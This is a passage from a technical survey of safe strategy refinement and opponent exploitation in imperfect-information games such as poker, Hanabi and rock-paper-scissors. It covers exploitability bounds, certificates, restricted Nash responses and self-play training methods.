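- A is the value that the blueprint left uncollected. It is the most the program could gain by changing only its play in the subgame while everyone else follows the blueprint.
- ε is the solve error, the part of A that the new strategy fails to collect.
- ΣM adds up the opponents' possible gains inside the subgame. Each M is how much more one opponent could earn there by best responding than it earned under the blueprint. It counts only the information sets where that opponent could earn more, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to lead there.
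- Θ limits how much the refinement can change the players' total payoff. It is zero if the total is constant, as in poker without a rake, the house's share of the pot.

The proof is based on each player's incentive to change strategy. The program's opponents still play the blueprint, so the program's best-response payoff doesn't change. Its current payoff falls by at most ε, so its gain from switching to a best response rises by at most ε.

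An opponent's gain can rise because its best-response payoff increases, by at most its own M, or because its current payoff falls. If the total payoff is constant, the other players receive whatever this opponent loses. The program receives A − ε, and each other opponent receives at most its own M. If the total can change, Θ accounts for the change. The rise in the gap is therefore at most the larger of ε and A − ε + ΣM + Θ, which is slightly stronger than the formula above.

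None of the four terms is redundant. In the two-player example, A accounts for the whole increase from 1 to 2, and in the payment example, player three's M accounts for the increase from 0 to 1. If a program switches from a move worth 1 to a move worth 0, ε accounts for the increase in the gap. Θ matters if the program switches between two moves that are equally good for it and the new one lowers an opponent's payoff by 1. No margin reflects this loss, but the opponent may now do better by avoiding the subgame.

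### Checking a refinement afterwards

The resolving gadget cannot enforce these limits with several opponents, because it has only one set of starting odds and each opponent needs a different set. An opponent's odds must leave out its own earlier actions but include those of the other opponents. Li and Huang tried the standard gadget on three-player Kuhn poker with a blueprint whose gap was only 0.0014. The gadget gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 for a refinement that changed nothing. With the right odds, those margins were −0.093 and −0.0026.

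They instead calculate a bound after each refinement and use it as a certificate. The program computes each opponent's best response inside the subgame and returns to the blueprint if the bound exceeds a chosen tolerance. Their poker tests used a version of the bound that accounts for how much each player could already gain under the blueprint. This version is tighter because a player's small gain can grow without affecting the largest gain among the players.

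Li and Huang tested three ways of refining a strategy. The first replaced the program's play in the subgame with a best response to the blueprint opponents. The second used the standard gadget, and the third used a gadget with odds that included every player's actions. For each method, they made 56 refinements in three-player Kuhn poker and 540 in three-player Leduc hold'em, from blueprints of varying quality. They counted a refinement as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 of an ante, the chip each player puts in before the deal.

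| Game | Method | Harmful without the certificate | Accepted by the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget with adjusted odds | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget with adjusted odds | 2% | 87% |

The certificate accepted no harmful refinements, but it rejected many harmless ones. With the standard gadget in Kuhn poker, 71% of refinements were harmless, but it accepted only 41%. The largest increase it accepted was 0.018. With a tolerance of zero, it rejected every refinement in Kuhn poker and about half of those in Leduc hold'em.

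The percentages for harm do not show how often refinement made the program itself easier to beat, because the gap can also rise when the program profits from an opponent's mistake.

Smaller changes were less often harmful here too. When Li and Huang moved only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the standard gadget's solution in Kuhn poker, the share of harmful refinements fell from 29% to 2%, but the program's average gain against the blueprint opponents also fell, from 0.0082 to 0.0020 of an ante.

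In six-player Kuhn poker, best responding was harmful in all 11 cases, and each gadget was harmful in 4 of 11. The certificate accepted the 7 harmless refinements from each gadget. Computing the certificate took about 27 seconds, while solving the gadget took 170 minutes. Calculating the gap directly took about as long as computing the certificate, because the subgame was such a large part of the game. In a separate test with a fixed subgame, the certificate took 2 milliseconds however large the rest of the game was, while the time for the direct calculation rose from 2 to 145 milliseconds as the game grew 64 times larger.

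### What the certificate leaves open

A program can use a certificate to reject a bad refinement, but the certificate doesn't help it find a good one. After a long calculation, the program may have to return to its blueprint, and the certificate doesn't limit the size of the blueprint's own gap. The bounds also add up when a program refines its strategy repeatedly. Five refinements, each accepted with a tolerance of 0.02, could together raise the gap by 0.10.

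The theorem requires best responses that continue to the end of the game, so it does not cover searches that stop early and estimate the rest, as Pluribus's did. An opponent's best response might fall outside the few continuations the search considered, and the program would underestimate the harm. Li and Huang call this the main open problem.

A small gap also doesn't limit how much the program can lose. If players one and two both choose left in the matching game, the gap is 0, but if player two switches to right, player one's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The gap doesn't reflect this loss because player two also loses 1 by switching. But player three gains 2, so players two and three could profit by agreeing to share their winnings.

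### Teams

A player can guard against such agreements by treating the other players as a team. In the matching game, player one would then choose at random, which guarantees an average of 0.50 whatever the others do. But player one would give up the 1 it could get by coordinating with a friendly player two.

In an adversarial team game, two sides have opposite payoffs, and teammates share the same goal. Teammates can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during play, as in bridge or when poker players collude. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so teammates may still gain by changing their strategies together. The usual solution is to imagine a coordinator who plays for the whole team but cannot use one member's private information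 when acting for another.

*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, a team game can be converted into a two-player zero-sum game with equivalent equilibria. This restores the two-sided structure that the safety proof needs, but the converted game may be exponentially larger. In *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* (2022), Zhang, Carminati and colleagues use a more compact representation and extend max-margin solving to it. They prove that the team's strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint if the program refines every subgame it reaches and builds each refinement on the last. Their algorithm always keeps the current strategy as an option, so it can stop early without making the strategy worse.

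Safe refinement never raised exploitability in tests on 16 versions of poker, Liar's dice and a simplified bridge endgame, each with a team facing one opponent. When each refinement had as much time as one step of solving the whole game, it closed an average of 39% of the difference between the blueprint's worst-case result and the equilibrium value. With five times as long, it closed about 65% on average, although individual results ranged from 8.5% to 95%. In four-player Kuhn poker, a team of three playing its blueprint averaged −0.354 against a best response. Refinement raised this to −0.046, compared with −0.030 at equilibrium. These games were small enough to solve exactly, and finding a team's best response is a hard problem in general.

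If all the players are on the same team, nobody is trying to exploit them, so refinement is safe if it doesn't lower their average score. Lerer and colleagues studied this in Hanabi, where players see one another's cards but not their own. In the simplest version of their method, one player searches while the others follow a blueprint known to everyone. The searching player simulates each possible action, assuming everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, and picks the one with the highest average score. Lerer and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the expected score, apart from an error that shrinks with more simulations.

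The guarantee fails if several players search independently. Each interprets the others' actions as blueprint moves when they are not, and so draws the wrong conclusions about the hidden cards. Lerer and colleagues fix this by having every player reproduce the others' searches using the same random numbers.

A player must repeat a teammate's search for every set of observations the teammate might have had, which can mean nearly 10 million searches in two-player Hanabi. When limited to 10,000 searches, the players waited for later hints to rule out possibilities and used the blueprint when necessary, and they could still search on 86% of turns. Search raised the best score for two-player Hanabi from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25.

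### Mediators

Players with partly conflicting interests can also coordinate through a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator privately recommends moves, and no player benefits from ignoring the advice. For example, a traffic light tells one driver to go and the other to stop, and neither gains by disobeying. In a longer game, the mediator gives its recommendations one at a time.

In *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Ling and Fang (2022) let the mediator refine its plan during play. They call a refinement safe if, for every recommendation, the player either gains nothing by disobeying or gains no more than under the blueprint. A fully safe refinement also keeps the players' total payoff at least as high as under the blueprint when everyone obeys.

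Before the game reaches a subgame, a player deciding whether to obey has to consider how the mediator would refine every subgame that might follow. Ling and Fang therefore set a minimum payoff at the entry to each subgame for players who have obeyed, and a maximum for those who have not. They divide any slack among the subgames in advance, much as a poker program must divide a gift. If every refinement stays within these limits, the complete plan is safe. The blueprint always meets the limits, so the mediator can always fall back on it.

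The refinement method covers only two-player games without chance events, which rules out poker. It was tested in a small version of Battleship, where players gained 1 for sinking the opponent's ship and lost 2 when their own sank, so their total payoff was higher when fewer ships sank. In the largest game, with six squares per player, refining a blueprint of random play raised the total payoff by about 0.167 per game, and each refinement took at most ten seconds. In the smallest, with three squares per player, refinement brought no improvement.

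## Can an agent exploit a weak opponent without becoming exploitable?

Equilibrium play can win less against a weak opponent than a strategy that targets the opponent's mistakes. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always throwing paper wins an average of 0.25 per round against this player, while the equilibrium strategy of choosing uniformly at random only breaks even. But an opponent who noticed the constant paper could switch to scissors and win 1 every round.

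One compromise is to mix the two strategies, for example by throwing paper in a random third of rounds and playing the equilibrium in the rest. The table compares this mixture with a better compromise.

| Program's strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Random (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Best response in 1/3 of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 0.083 | 0.333 |
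| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper (best response) | 0.25 | 1 |

The simple mixture throws scissors 2/9 of the time, although scissors does worst against this opponent. Dropping scissors doubles the gain for the same risk.

The opponent may also be pretending to be weak. Throwing too much rock loses nothing on average against a program that plays at random, so a deceptive opponent can do it until the program starts throwing more paper, then switch to scissors. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the problem of "being taught and exploited".

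### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a systematic way to choose a compromise. The method modifies the game so that, in each hand, chance secretly decides whether the opponent must follow the program's model of them, which happens with probability p, or can play anything. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

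An opponent who is free to choose will play a best response. Measured from the value of the original game, a strategy is therefore worth

p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability,

where the gain is how much more than the value of the game it earns against the model. If p is 0.75 in the example, throwing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds is worth 0.75 × 0.167 − 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.042. Random play is worth 0, and "always paper" is worth −0.0625. The solution depends on p as follows:

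- **Below 2/3:** play at random.
- **Between 2/3 and 8/9:** throw rock a third of the time and paper two thirds.
- **Above 8/9:** always throw paper.

Raising p therefore lets the program win more against the model, but makes it more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the program's, because such a strategy would also be worth more in the modified game.

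The risk is also bounded. An equilibrium strategy of the original game is worth at least 0 in the modified game, so the solution must be too, and its exploitability is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times its gain. But a designer learns the exact exploitability only after solving the game. A deceptive opponent can win up to that amount in every round until the program changes its strategy.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em. They typically modelled each target program from 5 million hands of its play, then computed a best response and a restricted response. They chose p so that the restricted response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/h in a simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings (mbb/h) in the full game. The averages cover eight opponents, including the target.

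| Target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets but did badly against most other programs. The one trained on A60 lost 701 mbb/h to A80, a very weak program. The restricted responses won less against their targets and avoided such large losses. Across all eight opponents, however, they did about as well as the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56 mbb/h, so exploitation paid off mainly against the opponents they were trained to exploit.

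In another test, a program switched among four counter-strategies according to its results over 1,000 hands. Against two unfamiliar programs, it won more than the near-equilibrium program when the counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses.

A model may be accurate in common situations but little more than a guess in rare ones. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* therefore lets p vary between information sets, so that the program relies more on its model where it has more data.

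### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some risk from the first hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, instead look for ways a program can exploit an opponent over a series of games while still averaging at least the value of the game against anyone. They prove that the program can do this with non-equilibrium strategies only if the opponent is able to give gifts. A gift is a strategy that does worse than a best response against at least one of the program's equilibrium strategies.

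Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw averages 0 against random play. Even an opponent who always throws rock gives the program no gifts, so the program can never safely throw paper more often.

Both kinds of weakness occur in Kuhn's three-card poker. The timid player two never calls with the queen, which loses nothing against any of player one's equilibrium strategies, so player one has no safe way to start exploiting it. A player two who always calls with the jack, however, gives up 1/6 of a chip per hand against the equilibrium strategy that always bets the king.

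The algorithm keeps a budget k, which starts at 0. In each game, it does the following:

1. Among all strategies exploitable for at most k, it plays the one that earns the most against its model of the opponent.
2. It works out what that strategy earns on average against what the opponent actually did.
3. It adds this amount to k and subtracts the value of the game.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent, but not the program, could also forfeit a round and lose 1. If the opponent forfeits while the program is playing at random, the budget rises to 1. The program can then choose to throw paper in the next round instead of playing at random, which risks exactly 1. The budget rises to 2 if the opponent throws rock and falls to 0 if the opponent throws scissors, in which case the program goes back to playing at random.

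The program never risks more than its budget, so the budget can never become negative. The budget equals the program's total expected winnings above the value of the game, so that total cannot be negative either. This proves safety over the whole series, although a single game can have a negative expected result. To deceive the program, an opponent must first give up some expected winnings, and it can at most win back what it gave up.

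The second step averages over the program's own random choices, because a program that risked its actual winnings would not be safe. Suppose such a program plays at random in the first round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors and wins, which happens a third of the time. If it treats this win of 1 as its budget and throws paper in the second round, an opponent who knows the algorithm will throw scissors and win 1. If the program plays at random again after a draw or a loss, it averages −1/3 over the two rounds. The budget should have stayed at 0 because the first win was luck, as any throw by the opponent averages 0 against random play.

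Hidden information makes the budget harder to calculate. If a poker hand ends in a fold, the program may never see the opponent's cards, so it cannot be sure whether the opponent made a mistake. To remain safe, it has to assume the opponent held the cards that would make any mistake smallest, given the play it saw.

The algorithm also needs the value of the game and has to solve for a new whole-game strategy each time. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) identifies this calculation as one of the main obstacles to using the algorithm in large games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the approach to programs that have only an approximate equilibrium, such as those for no-limit hold'em.

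### Exploitation inside a subgame

Liu and colleagues avoid solving the whole game by exploiting the opponent only in the subgames that come up. Their method, safe exploitation search, chooses the strategy that maximises

α × (average margin) + (1 − α) × (smallest margin).

The average margin weights each hand's margin by the program's estimate of how likely the opponent is to hold that hand. If α is 0, the method is max-margin solving. If α is 1, it is unsafe refinement with the program's estimate of the opponent in place of the blueprint's probabilities.

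In Coin Toss, for example, suppose player two has the poor blueprint that sometimes forfeits, and correctly estimates that the coin is heads in 60% of the tosses player one chooses to play. For any α below 5/6, the method returns the max-margin strategy, which guesses Heads 5/8 of the time. Above 5/6, it switches to always guessing Heads.

| Player two's strategy | Average per guess, if 60% of coins are heads | Exploitability |
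|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Heads 5/8 (α below 5/6) | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| Heads 3/4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always Heads (α above 5/6) | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on exploitability:

exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

- σ* is again the least exploitable strategy within reach of subgame changes alone.
- Δ is the largest difference, at any entry to a subgame, between what the opponent earns under the blueprint and what a best responder could earn against σ*.
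- τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of an opponent's hand and its probability under equilibrium play.

The bound applies only if (2τ + 1)α is less than 1. If τ is 0.5, for example, the last term is 2Δ when α is 0 and 5Δ when α is 0.3, and there is no bound once α reaches 0.5. An opponent who plays very differently from the equilibrium makes τ large, so the guarantee is weakest against the opponents who may be most exploitable. A deceptive opponent can also weaken the guarantee by distorting the estimate.

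In one poker test with a small error in the estimate, raising α from 0 to 0.3 increased winnings by about a fifth and slightly reduced exploitability. Raising it to 1 cut winnings by more than a third and nearly doubled exploitability. A version based on restricted Nash response, which also relied on the model for the opponent's play inside the subgame, did much worse. At its highest setting, it lost to the opponent it was trying to exploit and was 33 times as exploitable as at its lowest.

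Ge and colleagues object that safe exploitation search may return a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, as it does in Coin Toss when α is high. The search also needs a well-chosen α, and the harm may build up if the program refines its play repeatedly. Their method, OX-Search, maximises the average margin while keeping every margin non-negative. In Coin Toss, it guesses Heads 3/4 of the time. This earns twice as much per guess as the max-margin strategy and is exactly as exploitable as the blueprint.

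OX-Search is therefore safe in the same sense as safe refinement, and the proof holds no matter how wrong the model is. A deceptive opponent can't win more than a best responder could have won against the blueprint.

How much a program can safely exploit an opponent depends on how exploitable its blueprint already is. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the blueprint throws rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. It loses 0.25 per round to an opponent who always throws scissors. Throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each wins 0.25 per round from that opponent and is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the blueprint were already unexploitable, the program could not move away from it without becoming more exploitable.

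In practice, OX-Search enforces its limits with a penalty of adjustable strength β. If β is too small, exploitability can rise by up to the game's payoff range divided by β. In tests on Leduc hold'em and flop hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint even when its estimates were poor, whereas safe exploitation search became more exploitable than the blueprint in Leduc. OX-Search also won more than competing methods when opponents had changed their strategy since the program modelled them.

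### Mistakes beyond the search depth

Safe exploitation search and OX-Search use only the opponent's behaviour before the subgame. They assume best play afterwards, so they miss any later mistakes.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives an example from Battleship on a two-by-two board with one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. An earlier method, which assumed best play beyond its search depth, earned only the game value of 0.25 when it searched one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. It found the winning placement only when it searched three of the opponent's moves ahead.

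The newer method searches two copies of the game, as restricted Nash response does. In one copy, the opponent follows the model to the end of the game. In the other, the opponent plays freely until the search stops, then chooses among several complete strategies. In both copies, the program also chooses among several strategies at that point. In the Battleship example, this method always wins, even when it searches only one move ahead.

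In Leduc hold'em, the researchers used an opponent that only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second. The new method won 2.3 per hand, compared with 1 for the earlier one. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the averages were much closer, at 2.54 and 2.48. The program relied entirely on its opponent model in these tests, so it had no protection against deception.

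With p below 1, the method provably finds a restricted Nash response if both players can choose from every sensible strategy where the search stops. That is rarely practical. Battleship on a five-by-five board would require about 10²⁵ strategies. In Leduc hold'em, the program had only two to choose from and could not find an unexploitable strategy at any setting.

### Learning to adapt

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a single neural network to model an opponent and respond to it. The network receives the history of play and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different situations. In the first phase of training, it learned to predict opponents' actions while its own actions came from an equilibrium strategy. In the second, it learned to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each opponent. The mixture was entirely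 best response for very weak opponents and up to 35% equilibrium for strong ones.

Caen and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 12 opponents it had not met in training. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did with the same cards, mostly because it gained 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent. It did better than equilibrium play against eight opponents and worse against four, including a loss of 0.171 against one that called slightly too often. They suggest that it bluffed too much against this opponent, which rarely folded.

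StratFormer has no proven safety bound. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play, which Caen and colleagues describe as near-equilibrium safety. But an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit it, and they did not report how much a best-responding opponent could win. They leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work. The network relies partly on running averages, so a false pattern could keep influencing its play after a deceptive opponent had stopped using that pattern.

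### Certifying a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to restricted responses but check each one before using it, much as they did for refinements with several players. Their program, CS-RNR, starts with equilibrium play and periodically does the following:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in broadly similar situations.
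2. It calculates a range that is likely to contain the opponent's true rate for each action. These ranges allow for the program checking them repeatedly as data comes in.
3. If a whole range lies clearly above or below the equilibrium rate, it adds the smallest deviation consistent with the range to its model of the opponent.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model for different values of p.
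5. It calculates the exact exploitability of each and plays only a strategy that stays within a fixed budget.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an earlier method that uses statistics to build a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's real one, so it is safe only with high probability. CS-RNR's safety does not depend on its opponent model. If the model is wrong, CS-RNR may choose an unprofitable strategy, but it will never exceed the budget.

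Li and Huang tested CS-RNR in Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table gives averages over 24 opponents towards the end of 800 hands. All but the first two methods had to learn about the opponent during play.

| Method | Gain over equilibrium play (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | About 0 |
| Best response to the opponent's actual strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
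| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing in a best response was far riskier than a restricted response that earned about as much. Fixing p at 0.5 also worked well, but nothing guaranteed that it would stay within the budget. In another test, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

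CS-RNR also faced an opponent that played badly at first, then switched to a best response once CS-RNR began to exploit it. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget. Against an opponent that played a best response in every hand, CS-RNR's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips, while its average loss without the budget was 1.79.

The program is proven to lose at most 0.15 chips per hand on average, even against an opponent who knows its current strategy. This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the program can take this risk before the opponent has given anything away. In principle, a deceptive opponent could keep winning small amounts indefinitely.

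The program is also slow to gather evidence. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, it needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands provided only 40 to 155 observations of each type of situation. Among 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, it began exploiting one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, a best responder could have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each of three opponents with a single glaring weakness. CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situation rarely came up.

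In Leduc, computing a strategy took 6.6 seconds and checking it took about three milliseconds. But the check requires an exact best response, so it can't be used in full no-limit hold'em. Li and Huang leave to future work an approximation that still gives a reliable upper limit on what any opponent could win.

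## Does further training always make an agent less exploitable?

A program can become more exploitable during training as well as when it refines its strategy during play. Many programs learn two-player zero-sum games by self-play, in which copies of an agent compete against one another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason to expect this to work: each copy keeps looking for new ways to attack the other, so the agent should gradually find and fix its own weaknesses.

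That reasoning can fail even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player throws paper 34% of the time, and rock and scissors 33% each. An opponent can win at most 0.01 per round on average, by always throwing scissors. The player now trains against a partner who throws rock 36% of the time, and paper and scissors 32% each. Paper averages 0.04 against this partner, rock 0 and scissors −0.04, so the player learns to throw paper every time. Its average score against the partner rises from 0.0004 to 0.04, but its exploitability rises from 0.01 to 1, the maximum in this game.

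### Cycling in self-play

If the partner also learns, it switches to scissors. The player then switches to rock, the partner to paper, and so on. Each new strategy beats the one it trained against in every round but is still exploitable for 1.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that some learning algorithms cannot represent random strategies, so they can never do better than this. Policy-gradient methods can represent them. These methods estimate how changing each action's probability would affect the average result, then shift the probabilities to raise it. But in self-play these gradual changes generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic too, because each player is adjusting to a strategy that is also changing.

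One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier ones. Suppose both players start with rock and switch to a new throw whenever it is at least as good as the old one. They then choose paper twice, followed by scissors three times.

| Strategies so far | Exploitability of the latest | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 |
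| Rock, paper, paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors | 1 | 1/6 |

To play the average, a program picks one of its past strategies at random before each game and follows it to the end. The average approaches an equilibrium, but Rudolph and colleagues note that this may take many rounds, and with neural networks each round requires solving a complete learning problem. CFR also relies on averaging, so in both cases the program should play the average rather than the latest strategy.

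Regularisation, such as penalising departures from a magnet, makes the latest strategy itself converge. A fixed magnet usually leaves some exploitability, but *NashDreamer* explains that the periodic resets in Regularized Nash Dynamics produce a series of solutions that converges to a true equilibrium. A moving magnet caused problems during play because unsafe refinement held the opponent's earlier choices fixed, whereas training on the whole game lets both players change all their choices.

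### A guarantee for policy gradients

*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proves that the final strategies from three regularised policy-gradient methods reach an approximate equilibrium. An earlier theorem in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) guaranteed only that some pair of strategies produced during training would be close to an equilibrium of the regularised game, so a designer would still have to work out which pair.

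The number of training steps in the new theorem grows polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. The theorem has several conditions:

- The game has two players, is zero-sum and has perfect recall.
- Each player's payoff includes a regularisation term that favours randomness.
- The players take turns to update their strategies, and one learns faster than the other.
- Every action keeps at least a small probability.
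- Before some games, chosen at random, each player picks one of their own information sets and takes the actions that lead towards it. They then return to their normal strategy.

The main obstacle is that a player reaches a late decision only by making several earlier choices, so the average payoff depends on products of probabilities. In such problems, a method that makes small improvements might stop at a strategy that no small change would improve but a large one would. Kalogiannis and Farina show that this does not happen here, because the payoff against a fixed opponent is linear in the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's actions. The forced exploration keeps those probabilities above zero, which lets the result carry over to individual decisions.

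The different learning speeds also matter because the faster player stays close to a best response to the slower player's strategy. The slower player is therefore in effect improving its result against a best responder, whereas the rock-paper-scissors player was improving its result against one partner's habits.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that exploitability falls at every step. It also covers strategies with separate parameters for each information set, whereas a neural network shares parameters among them. In Kuhn's poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and a small version of dark hex, variants of one of the methods reduced exploitability over time and compared well with CFR. *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* proves a related result for players who see only the rewards of the actions they took.

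### Growing a population of strategies

Another approach is to keep every strategy the program has learned. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, repeats three steps:

1. It plays the strategies in each player's population against one another and records the average payoffs.
2. It finds an equilibrium of the restricted game in which both players must choose from their populations.
3. It trains a best response to each player's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the other player's population.

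*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that PSRO approximates an older algorithm called double oracle, which uses exact best responses. Double oracle stops when neither player has a new best response to add, and the players' mixtures of strategies are then an equilibrium of the whole game. In the worst case, this happens only after it has added every deterministic strategy. In a large game, designers have to stop much earlier, and the mixture they stop with may be more exploitable than the one they started with.

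A game with three strategies, A, B and C, reproduces the figures in an example from McAleer and colleagues. B wins a payoff of 1 against A, C wins 2 against B, and every other pairing is a draw. Both players start with only A. The table gives the exploitability of one player's mixture, while McAleer and colleagues add the two players' figures.

| Population | Double oracle plays | Exploitability | Anytime double oracle plays | Exploitability |
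|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | A 2/3, B 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

In the second round, B is the only equilibrium strategy in the restricted game because it beats A and C is not yet in the population. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) separates exploitability into what an opponent could win with strategies already in the population and how much more it could win with strategies outside it. For B, the first part is 0 and the second is 2, so testing B against the whole population would reveal no weakness.

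When McAleer and colleagues extended the example to nine strategies, double oracle's exploitability rose in every round except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that there is no general limit on how far exploitability can rise before the algorithm converges.

Anytime double oracle changes the second step. Each player still chooses from their own population, but the opponent may use any strategy in the game. If a player chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the opponent can win p by playing B or 2(1 − p) by playing C. The player minimizes the larger of these amounts by setting p to 2/3, which limits the loss to 2/3.

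With this change, exploitability cannot rise from one round to the next. The algorithm picks the mixture with the best worst-case result, and last round's mixture is always an option because the population only grows.

The exact method has to consider every strategy the opponent could use, which is impractical in a large game. Anytime PSRO instead trains a single attacker against the current mixture and keeps adjusting the mixture as the attacker improves. The guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker may be far from a best response.

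Anytime PSRO still did better than PSRO in most of McAleer and colleagues' tests. In 13-card Goofspiel, it reached lower approximate exploitability. In Leduc hold'em with neural networks, the two methods were about equally exploitable, but PSRO's results fluctuated more. The difference was clearest in a game where players choose points on a continuous surface. PSRO needed about 5 million practice games to become less exploitable than an untrained agent. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout, and its exploitability rarely rose.

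Researchers are still developing these methods, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), but a simpler approach may work better. Rudolph and colleagues compared the original PSRO with six other learning algorithms on five games, each with 6 million to 27 million information sets. They did 7,000 training runs and calculated the exact exploitability of each resulting strategy. Ordinary policy-gradient methods did best. These included PPO, a standard algorithm that researchers had often dismissed as unsound for games with hidden information. Like magnetic mirror descent, these methods encourage randomness and limit the size of each change. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in dark hex it found an equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

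Rudolph and colleagues caution against treating this as settled. Four of the five games are similar, they did not test Anytime PSRO or other later versions, and each run lasted only 10 million steps. Their preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm would have kept reducing exploitability with more training. Further training may therefore usually help in practice, even where no theorem guarantees it.

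### When a more detailed model makes play worse

Designers of poker programs have often tried to improve a blueprint by solving a more detailed model of the game, with fewer hands grouped together or more bet sizes. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues found in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) that the extra detail can make the resulting strategy more exploitable in the real game.

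They solved simplified versions of Leduc hold'em with a fixed bet size, then calculated how exploitable player one's strategy was in the full game. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is two chips. In every row but the last, player one learns only whether the face-up card matches their own.

| What player one can tell about their private card | Opponent has the same view | Opponent sees every detail |
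|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Whether it is a jack | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| Whether it is a king | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Exactly which card it is | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Exactly which card it is, and which card is face up | 0 | 0 |

When both players could tell only whether they held a king, the strategy was exploitable for 272.2. Letting them also tell a jack from a queen raised this to 359.9. Allowing more bet sizes could also make the strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version, a model that allowed only all-in bets produced a strategy exploitable for 238.0 thousandths of a chip per hand. Adding pot-sized bets raised the figure to 373.3, but adding two more sizes lowered it to 94.0.

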